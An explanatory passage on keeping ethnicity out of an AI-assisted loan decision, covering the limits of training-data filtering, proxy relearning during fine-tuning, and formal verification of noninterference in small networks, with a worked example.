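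Filtering suits rare technical knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, because few documents contain it. If 10 million tokens of training text deal with a dangerous technique, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 100,000, which may be too few to learn from. People's names are much more common. If only one in a thousand of the 12 trillion tokens in Gemma's training text was part of a name, the same filter would leave 120 million tokens of names, spread across text as varied as news reports and novels. Removing those too would mean training the model on text that hardly mentions people.

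A model can also relearn everyday associations after its initial training. If the lender fine-tunes a filtered model on its past decisions, the model may learn that applicants from one postcode were often refused, even if it has never read about ethnicity. A filtered model can also use any information supplied in its prompt, and a list of surnames by ethnic group is easier to find than instructions for making a nerve agent.

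### Keeping it out of the decision

The weakest form of prevention is to let the model infer ethnicity but prove that the result never changes the decision. This property is called noninterference, and formal verification can prove it if the network is small enough.

Suppose a small network takes the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, which is at least 10, and a group flag *a*, which is 0 or 1. One of its units computes

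max(0, 5*a* − income).

The expression 5*a* − income is at most 5 − 10 = −5, so the unit always outputs 0. The flag therefore has no effect through this unit at any permitted income, and the verifier has shown this without testing any applicants.

Other units output 0 for some applicants and a positive number for others. The verifier considers these two cases separately, because the unit follows a linear rule in each. To check the whole network, the verifier sets up two copies that receive the same application except for the flag, and searches all the cases for an application that produces different results. If there is none, the network satisfies noninterference.

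The number of cases can double with every unit. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases and a hundred give up to 1.3 × 10³⁰. Verifiers exclude most cases early with bounds like the one above, but because of this growth, such proofs suit small classifiers. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes the task easier by starting with networks that have not yet been trained on the data. A verifier called Fairify quickly proved these networks fair over their entire input space, although they were not very accurate. The later training is designed to preserve fairness. Gemma is far too large for case-by-case proof, and its input is free text instead of a few numbers.

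The lender could still use formal verification if Gemma only extracted figures from payslips and a small network made the decision. If that network does not receive the applicant's name or ethnicity, the regulator can see from its list of inputs that neither has a direct effect on the decision. A proof is more useful for an input the network needs for another purpose, such as the applicant's age, which may limit the length of the loan. But the proof would not cover Gemma. If Gemma reads debts less accurately for applicants with certain names, the verified network will base its decisions on the wrong figures.

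A proof of noninterference also leaves the inference promise open, since network A would pass although it guesses every applicant's ethnicity.
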